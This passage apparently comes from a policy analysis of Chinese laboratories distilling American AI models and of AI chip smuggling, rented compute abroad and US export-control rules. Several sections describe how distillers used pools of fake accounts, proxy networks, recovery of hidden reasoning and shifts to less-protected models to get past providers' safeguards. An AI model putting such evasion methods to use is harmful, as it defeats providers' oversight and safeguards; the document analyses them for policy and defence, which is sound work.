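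Their strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but neither is enough to support it, because a company can run a large, sophisticated campaign to get one ingredient of a model. The stated scale is also vague. Two billion tokens would be a tenth of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, while several hundred billion would be many times the size of that set.

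Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later. The earliest of the eight, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. Even then, most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original R1, the model that made people think DeepSeek had caught up.

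The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose outputs a company can train on without fake accounts. The campaigns may still have happened, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish. But the lists seem to include every American model whose output turned up somewhere in these companies' work, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they trained on and how much it helped.

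The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find with other providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Experiments give little reason to expect this to work well, because defences that change answers often harm honest customers as much as they harm student models. The agencies also say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to catch such changes.

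### Replies from China

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the article was published. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude for training.

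*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the allegations as preparation for sanctions on models and algorithms, and as a way to extend American domestic policy abroad. The analysis cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats around the world to draw attention to the issue.

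These objections concern motives and fairness, and the fake accounts could still exist even if the objections are entirely right. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is legal and widespread outside China too, which supports the objection that the practice is common. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to use a model's answers to build competing models. Lambert says that American academics and small developers worried about breaking these terms in 2022 and 2023, but largely stopped worrying because no provider took action against them.

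Reuters also provides some of the best evidence from outside the accusing companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. These documents are the distillers' own descriptions of their work, so the accusers' motives don't affect them. They confirm that the practice is common in China, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts or the use of fake accounts.

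### How much the answers help

From the February figures, Lambert concludes that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to be more than an early experiment, probably by a small team, and would make a negligible difference to its next model. Lambert considers the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more serious. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, they would have produced 150–400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thinks a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's is quite reasonable, so this much text could noticeably improve a model.

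Under the same assumption, Alibaba's total would be 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens. This probably overstates the amount of useful text, because an agent's request usually repeats the earlier steps of the task. The February judgement also looks dated given DeepSeek's later total. DeepSeek had more than 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign that Lambert dismissed, although some of the July exchanges were customers' requests.

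Besides the point about quantity, Lambert argues that finding a teacher whose answers help the student is itself a research problem. And in reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on, most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't do.

The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that distillation becomes more valuable with reinforcement learning because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, rejected this in a July podcast, *Open models recap*. Lambert thinks such grading would be too slow and expensive, because one company's final run involved 20 to 40 million attempts. Anthropic's evidence partly supports Thompson, since DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers. But even if all of DeepSeek's first 150,000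 exchanges had been grades, they would have covered less than 1% of a run that size. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would not have covered a whole run either, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were grades.

Cutting off access to rivals' models might not stop Chinese progress, even if the answers are useful. Distilled examples mostly give a model a start on a new kind of problem before reinforcement learning takes over. A laboratory can also get that start by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the best ones, or by paying human experts to write solutions. American laboratories pay experts on a large scale, and China has plenty of them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples from a teacher. These substitutes take longer and cost more, so a complete cut-off would still do some damage, mainly by raising costs. The damage would be greatest in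 fields where no open-weight model is a good teacher yet. With or without access, a laboratory has to do the harder parts of reinforcement learning itself, such as building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on.

Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April, said Chinese laboratories have also made progress because they had to make up for scarce computing with better engineering, such as models that use only some of their weights for each token.

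Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improves coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It adds that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when its training examples hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim. If both are right, a distiller could avoid Anthropic's account-level defences by staying well below the volumes that attract attention, and still gain abilities it never asked about.

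SCSP is more worried than Lambert, and describes how Chinese firms may be turning access to American models into lasting capabilities that reach state systems. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. SCSP also tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025, based on approximate values read from a chart.

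That pattern doesn't follow the reported campaigns very closely. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek was the only company that the NSA, CISA and FBI name as distilling. It tripled during the year in which they say several others were doing so. The leaders were improving too, so distillation may have kept the gap from growing even more. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering.

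Researchers could separate them by training the same base model twice, once on Claude's answers and once on an older open-weight model's, with everything else the same. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a comparison with a closed model, because the laboratory would have to reveal how it had extracted the answers. As a result, there is no public measurement of how much a student model gains per exchange from any of these campaigns.

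### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. According to SCSP, K3 scored 158 on the Epoch index, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. American officials soon accused Moonshot of cheating. According to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Fable while avoiding detection. In their September advisory, the agencies also said that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

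Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't clearly support this accusation, the most important of the year. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up after Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its account of Moonshot concerns Claude Opus, an older and less capable model. The government could have evidence from cloud providers or intelligence sources that Anthropic lacks or chose to leave out.

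Brand says that Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude because they pick up manners and personality in fine-tuning. A trace like that shows that a model learned from text Claude wrote. But neither it nor a watermark would show how much text there was, whether the developer got it by fraud or from a public web page, or whether it made the model more capable.

Lambert and Brand offer other reasons for K3's quality. Chinese laboratories have more computing power than a year earlier, few customers to serve, and small teams that concentrate on one model. They are also starting to buy training data from outside companies. If distillation were enough to produce a model like K3, they argue, other developers could easily catch up by distilling K3, and this hasn't happened. This is a good argument against the idea that copying answers explains everything, but it is less persuasive against a large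 contribution from distillation, since the other developers may lack Moonshot's computing power or its skill in reinforcement learning.

Fedasiuk takes a position between the two sides. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot itself for its earlier work on groups of cooperating agents. He therefore thinks stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He wants Washington to punish the fraud without banning distillation, partly because a ban would be impossible to enforce against customers who are entitled to the answers they receive.

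Users' impressions of Kimi are a poor guide to its abilities because Moonshot passed some requests to Claude. People who admired Kimi's answers on Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been reading Claude's. Anyone can avoid this problem by running a published copy of Kimi's weights.

### Volumes that account checks can catch

Even a very large campaign can involve only modest traffic per account. The last column below shows the reported exchanges per account per day.

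| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

A person who uses Claude for work could easily send 26 requests in a day, and a coding agent could send several hundred. The averages somewhat understate activity per active account, because Anthropic was banning some accounts as others opened. Still, a limit strict enough to stop Alibaba's typical account would also stop many paying customers.

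Rate limits mainly increase the number of accounts a distiller needs. At 26 requests a day, one account could collect a thousand answers in under six weeks. The *s1* experiment, which sent 59,029 questions to get its thousand examples, would need about 76 accounts for a month. A million requests in a month would take nearly 1,300 accounts, and 151 million over three months would take about 63,000. Someone has to open, pay for and replace those accounts, and each new one gives the provider another chance to notice what the accounts have in common.

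Providers therefore look for links between accounts. The signs Anthropic lists include shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and variations on one prompt sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. If that description is accurate, this kind of detection starts to work somewhere in the tens of thousands of requests. The smallest campaign that Anthropic has publicly attributed to a laboratory had about 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic also found a trial of some 12,000 requests in which a laboratory tested ways to extract Claude's reasoning, but a larger attack followed and may have led investigators back to the trial. Nobody knows how many campaigns of a few thousand requests have gone unnoticed.

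Some users may need only a small campaign. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, reports that Chinese military researchers have trained small specialised models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 and warns that such models may lose the original's safeguards. An institute that wants one narrow skill doesn't need examples of everything Claude can do, so its requests might number in the thousands and look like those of a small company.

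Distillation is thus small-quantity leakage when the distiller has a good base model and a narrow aim, and closer to bulk access when a company is trying to keep up with the leaders across many kinds of work. Account checks are unlikely to stop small-quantity leakage but can help against bulk access, though detecting a campaign is much easier than stopping it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

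Providers can close such pools faster by sharing information. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that identifies one proxy network may interrupt several laboratories. Sharing also matters because distillers move to models with weaker safeguards. After giving up on Fable, Zhipu turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought these were less well protected. A defence at one company may therefore achieve little until its competitors have something similar.

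A provider can also try to make each answer less useful for training, so that a student model would need more answers and distillation would depend even more on bulk access. Anthropic's summaries of Claude's reasoning serve this purpose, but several laboratories found ways to recover the full reasoning. Anthropic has since restricted what new API accounts can change in a conversation, and it now asks some customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

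### Resold and public conversations

All of these controls are designed for distillers that send the requests themselves. Some proxy services save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them to laboratories, usually without telling the users. Other records come from apps and routing services that log their traffic. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service under a shell company, apparently to collect them.

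A buyer of these records sends no requests to the provider. The prompts came from people doing their own work, so they contain none of the repetition that reveals a distiller. The conversations may also be better training data because they cover problems that customers actually have. However, the buyer can't choose the questions and may have to discard a large share of what it buys.

A provider still has some control over resellers. It can apply the same checks to a proxy service that runs thousands of false accounts as it does to a distiller, and closing the service cuts off its supply of new conversations. An app with a legitimate account and real users is much harder to catch, because its traffic is normal and it sells the conversations outside the provider's platform. Developers can also collect conversations that users post online, without a seller. Vicuna's developers got their ChatGPT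 conversations that way, and no limit on accounts could have prevented it.

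## Estimates of computing power obtained despite export controls

A laboratory that has collected millions of answers from a rival's model still needs chips to train on them and to serve the finished model. In 2023, CNAS argued that tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year would be tolerable, reasoning that China needs enough chips for several laboratories, not just one, to keep pace with the United States. Its best guess was that hundreds of smuggled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year.

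CNAS didn't expect the existing enforcement effort to meet that target. It estimated that determined smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, with the top of that range equal to about 4% of the AI chips it expected to be made worldwide in 2025.

Small leaks matter even less now, because training runs have grown. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run, though there may be larger ones because developers publish so little. Assuming for illustration that H100s sustain a fifth of their top rated speed, a run of that size takes 40,000 H100-years, which is 160,000 chips for three months or 500 chips for 80 years. At the usual fivefold annual growth, a run one year further along the trend would need 800,000 chips for three months.

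### How researchers estimate smuggling

Smugglers use shell companies and label their shipments as tea or toys, so researchers rely on the cases that come to light. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large lots directly from server makers, and send some of the chips on to China. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

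Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI discounts this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Blending the two estimates produces the median of 660,000.

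Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million worth arrived. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. The estimate will need a large correction if those are found in a Malaysian warehouse.

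The detection rate is an even weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If outsiders had detected 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, the true total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and three million at 10%. There is no good way to choose between those rates, and chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion at all.

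### Why the totals differ

CNAS's estimate of 140,000 and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 are much closer than they look, because the first is a number of chips for one year and the second is an amount of computing power for two years. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has a third estimate that extends CNAS's work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's own comparison of the three.

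| Year and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

In each year, Epoch AI counts roughly a quarter more chips than the other source and assumes the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. For 2025, it estimates that about half of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s or more. The Financial Times had reported that the B200 was the chip Chinese buyers most wanted and could most easily find.

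The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI's model of the black market uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro case became public.

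Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may come from ordinary variation in how the two countries record trade. But Malaysia is only one route, so the records fit a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and thought its count was almost certainly too low.

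Customs seizures are tiny by comparison. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes a haul of 72 servers declared as computer components. If each held eight chips, the haul would total 576, about as many as CNAS had hoped would get through in a year, but only 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that this is China's largest source of AI computing power.

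| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million. A companion article by ChinaTalk reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing China's models need, but its author admitted to a lot of guessing and warned that both estimates could be wrong. Estimates of the smuggled share vary partly because they are shares of different totals. In the table, smuggled chips are 16% of the total but 25% of the chips inside China. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third because it leaves out rented chips and has a higher estimate of smuggling. CNAS's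 median estimate of 10% is a share of the training capacity that China acquired during 2024.

Much of the renting happens openly. The Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, from a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years. These arrangements were legal when the Carnegie Endowment described them in May 2026, but a US rule issued in November now restricts them, as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

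The delay in sending signals between China and a data centre abroad is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it. The chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia, and a delay of a fraction of a second won't matter to an engineer in Beijing who starts the run and reads the results. Alibaba and ByteDance use such data centres, which is also direct evidence against ChinaTalk's objection. Splitting a run among many small rented clusters would be a more serious problem.

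Companies that rent chips abroad can also get their training data to them. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Their company had rented 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. It had used the same method before through a subsidiary in Singapore, but this time the data centre asked it to register a company in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny. Fortune (2025) reported that the engineers planned to take the finished models back to China and that the Malaysian government was checking the story.

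Tom's Hardware reported that each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4,800 terabytes. Eighty terabytes is about twice the capacity of the largest conventional hard drives of the time, so the real total may have been smaller. Sending 4,800 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second would take 44 days, and the engineers reportedly feared that such a long transfer would attract attention. The drives fitted into four people's luggage, whereas 300 of Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 servers weigh about 39 tonnes and need about three megawatts of electricity.

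If the company rented servers of that type, it had 2,400 chips. Running them for three months at a fifth of their rated speed would provide about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the estimate for training DeepSeek's R1 but only 1.5% of what training Grok 4 took. Customs officers have little chance of stopping this, because the data that goes in is usually legal to carry and the model that comes out could fit on one or two drives. An inspector would find large equipment only at the data centre, and the equipment's owner knows who is paying for it.

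### Legal sales and Chinese production

Before the controls began in October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time. Nvidia then designed weaker chips to comply with each version of the rules. The most important was the H20, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, according to ChinaTalk. Those count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does arithmetic slowly. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk says it may be better than an H100 for running a finished model. Totals in H100-equivalents therefore understate how many users China can serve.

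In 2026 the United States also licensed sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping the chips. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, this would be about 80,000 H200s, or half the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers supplied in all of 2024.

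China's own production is larger but still small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smugglers brought in, so part of what is counted as domestic production relies on leaked components. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

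According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest data centre in the world. In theory, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower.

### How far the controls reduced the total

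Enforcement completely failed to stop small quantities of chips from getting through. CNAS had hoped to limit smuggling to hundreds of chips a year at most, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. However, the government had hardly funded a serious attempt at enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from only three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. A better-funded agency might have stopped many more large shipments, even if it could never have stopped a few hundred chips.

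China still has far less computing power than the United States. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10–15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. All the chips smuggled into China by then had about as much computing power as one American laboratory, xAI.

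The controls don't account for the whole gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. Prices are better evidence that the controls had an effect. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers wouldn't pay that if they could get enough chips legally. But a September 2024 Financial Times article cited by CNAS reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so any shortage at that time can't have been very severe for companies willing to rent.

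Some analysts think the controls have also failed to limit China's total computing power. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk puts the share at slightly more than half and considers the controls effectively powerless over chips that Chinese laboratories can rent. If Epoch AI's upper estimate of 1.6 million is right, smugglers supplied most of the computing power inside China. On this view, the controls mainly changed how China got its chips and what it paid for them.

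*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the controls would largely fail even with better enforcement, because developers can improve their models through more efficient methods and because a country also benefits from spreading smaller models through its economy. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model at low cost. But this argument concerns what China can do with its chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited how many it has. DeepSeek's success also supports the claim that a given level of capability gets cheaper over time more strongly than the claim that China can match the leading developers.

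The strongest evidence that the controls kept computing power from China is the amount it might have bought without them. According to CFR, an American think tank, sales of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also have roughly doubled ChinaTalk's total for everything China owns or rents. Nvidia might not have had that many to sell, and Beijing might not have allowed the purchase, since it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington permitted them again. But even a much smaller order would have exceeded the estimated amount smuggled in any one year.

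Smuggling also has to keep growing to maintain China's relative position. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than worldwide sales of new computing capacity, which have grown about 2.5-fold a year. But the quantities needed to keep pace are becoming very large. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, three times the median estimate for everything smuggled into China in two years.

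For a single laboratory, the number of chips it can connect matters more than the national total. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were in one cluster, they could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks. But one Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled ones. Lots of that size are enough for experiments or for running a stolen model, but they wouldn't get a laboratory near the frontier. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve much larger lots, but no public record shows how many of those chips ended up in the same building.

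## What followed when governments changed the rules

The United States changed its rules on AI chips, weights and models at least five times between January 2025 and November 2026. If a control works, introducing or dropping it should have a visible effect, such as a delayed model, a higher price or a cancelled order. But several of these changes came within months of one another, and the most ambitious was never enforced.

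| Date | Change | Chips | Weights and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Worldwide licences, national caps | Licences for the most advanced closed weights |
| May 2025 | Government says it won't enforce that rule | Caps dropped | Licences dropped |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Looser | No change |
| June 2026 | Licence letter on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | No change | Tighter, then partly reversed |
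| November 2026 | Rule on chips rented abroad | Tighter | Classification for weights removed |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The new rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 close allies could go on buying almost freely, while embargoed countries still faced a presumption of refusal. Each remaining country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. The US government could double that limit for a country that promised to protect the chips.

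A company in one of those middle countries could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS considered this well below what a leading model needs. Running at a fifth of their rated speed, 1,700 H100s would take more than 23 years to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's.

These small orders didn't count towards the national cap, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Thirty companies buying the maximum could therefore have imported as many chips in one year as the cap allowed in three. CSIS also pointed out that a buyer that had used up its allowance could order through another company, and that BIS would rely mostly on buyers to report their own totals. The exemption was harmless if the buyers were really separate, but smugglers set up shell companies to look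 like separate buyers.

Data centre operators who accepted strict security conditions could have had many more chips. Their allowance, per company and per country, started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to about 5.1 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep such operators about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Raising the allowance over time was a serious attempt to stop the limit going out of date, as fixed thresholds do, but it may still have been too slow. The allowance grew eightfold in two years, while the computing used to train leading models would grow 25-fold at its usual rate. The comparison is rough, because developers also get more computing by running their chips for longer.

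However, BIS said that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the military and intelligence services of embargoed countries, for example with calculations for weapons design. Elsewhere, it worried about clusters large enough to train leading models. On that view, the few hundred smuggled chips a year that CNAS was willing to tolerate would be a small problem for AI training but possibly a large one for weapons design.

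The rule was also the first to put model weights under export control, through a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would presume against granting any licence for them, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), though companies from the allied countries had an exception. BIS's reason was that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. So a firm in a middle country could buy 1,700 H100s without a licence but could not receive a copy of such a model's weights. The rule put no new restrictions on published weights or API access, so it would have done nothing about distillation.

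A licence requirement binds the owner of the weights, not someone trying to steal them, so its main effect on theft would have been indirect. Developers could have stored their best models abroad only under strict security conditions, which might have meant fewer copies in badly protected places. The requirement would not have made it harder to steal weights from a data centre in the United States.

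Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Estimates of smuggling to China rose steeply in 2025, but since the caps never took effect, nobody can tell whether they would have reduced it.

### The 2026 rule on rented chips

For years American law treated buying a chip abroad and renting one differently. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to buy advanced chips. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim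 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy a server but not to rent the same server from a Malaysian owner.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. It requires a licence above 12 million TPP of computing for Chinese and other embargoed customers, and Morrison Foerster adds that this also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive. How many chips the threshold allows depends on the model:

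| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| A chip with 21,000 TPP | 21,000 | About 570 |
| B200, counted as 2.5 H100s | About 39,600 | About 300 |

The middle row matters because in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

At a fifth of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about 53 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. In five months, they could do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek's R1. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, the same chips could train a model as good as R1 in under three weeks by late 2028. The threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training in one place, at least today, but too high to prevent a company from training a useful model. It also would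 not stop anyone from using stolen weights, because 760 H100s could run 47 copies of a model with a trillion weights, at 16 chips per copy.

The limit applies to one data centre, or to several networked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres, or 15,000 in all. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could easily serve customers, since each copy of a finished model can run on its own. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, reports a forecast by the research firm of the same name that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models overseas. If they do, the rule will increase demand for the limited supply of chips inside China, but some rented chips will remain available to them.

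*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The exemption looks hard to police, because a cluster that recommends videos could train a language model later the same day. The Bucy report dismissed buyers' promises about end use fifty years ago for much the same reason.

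The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions.

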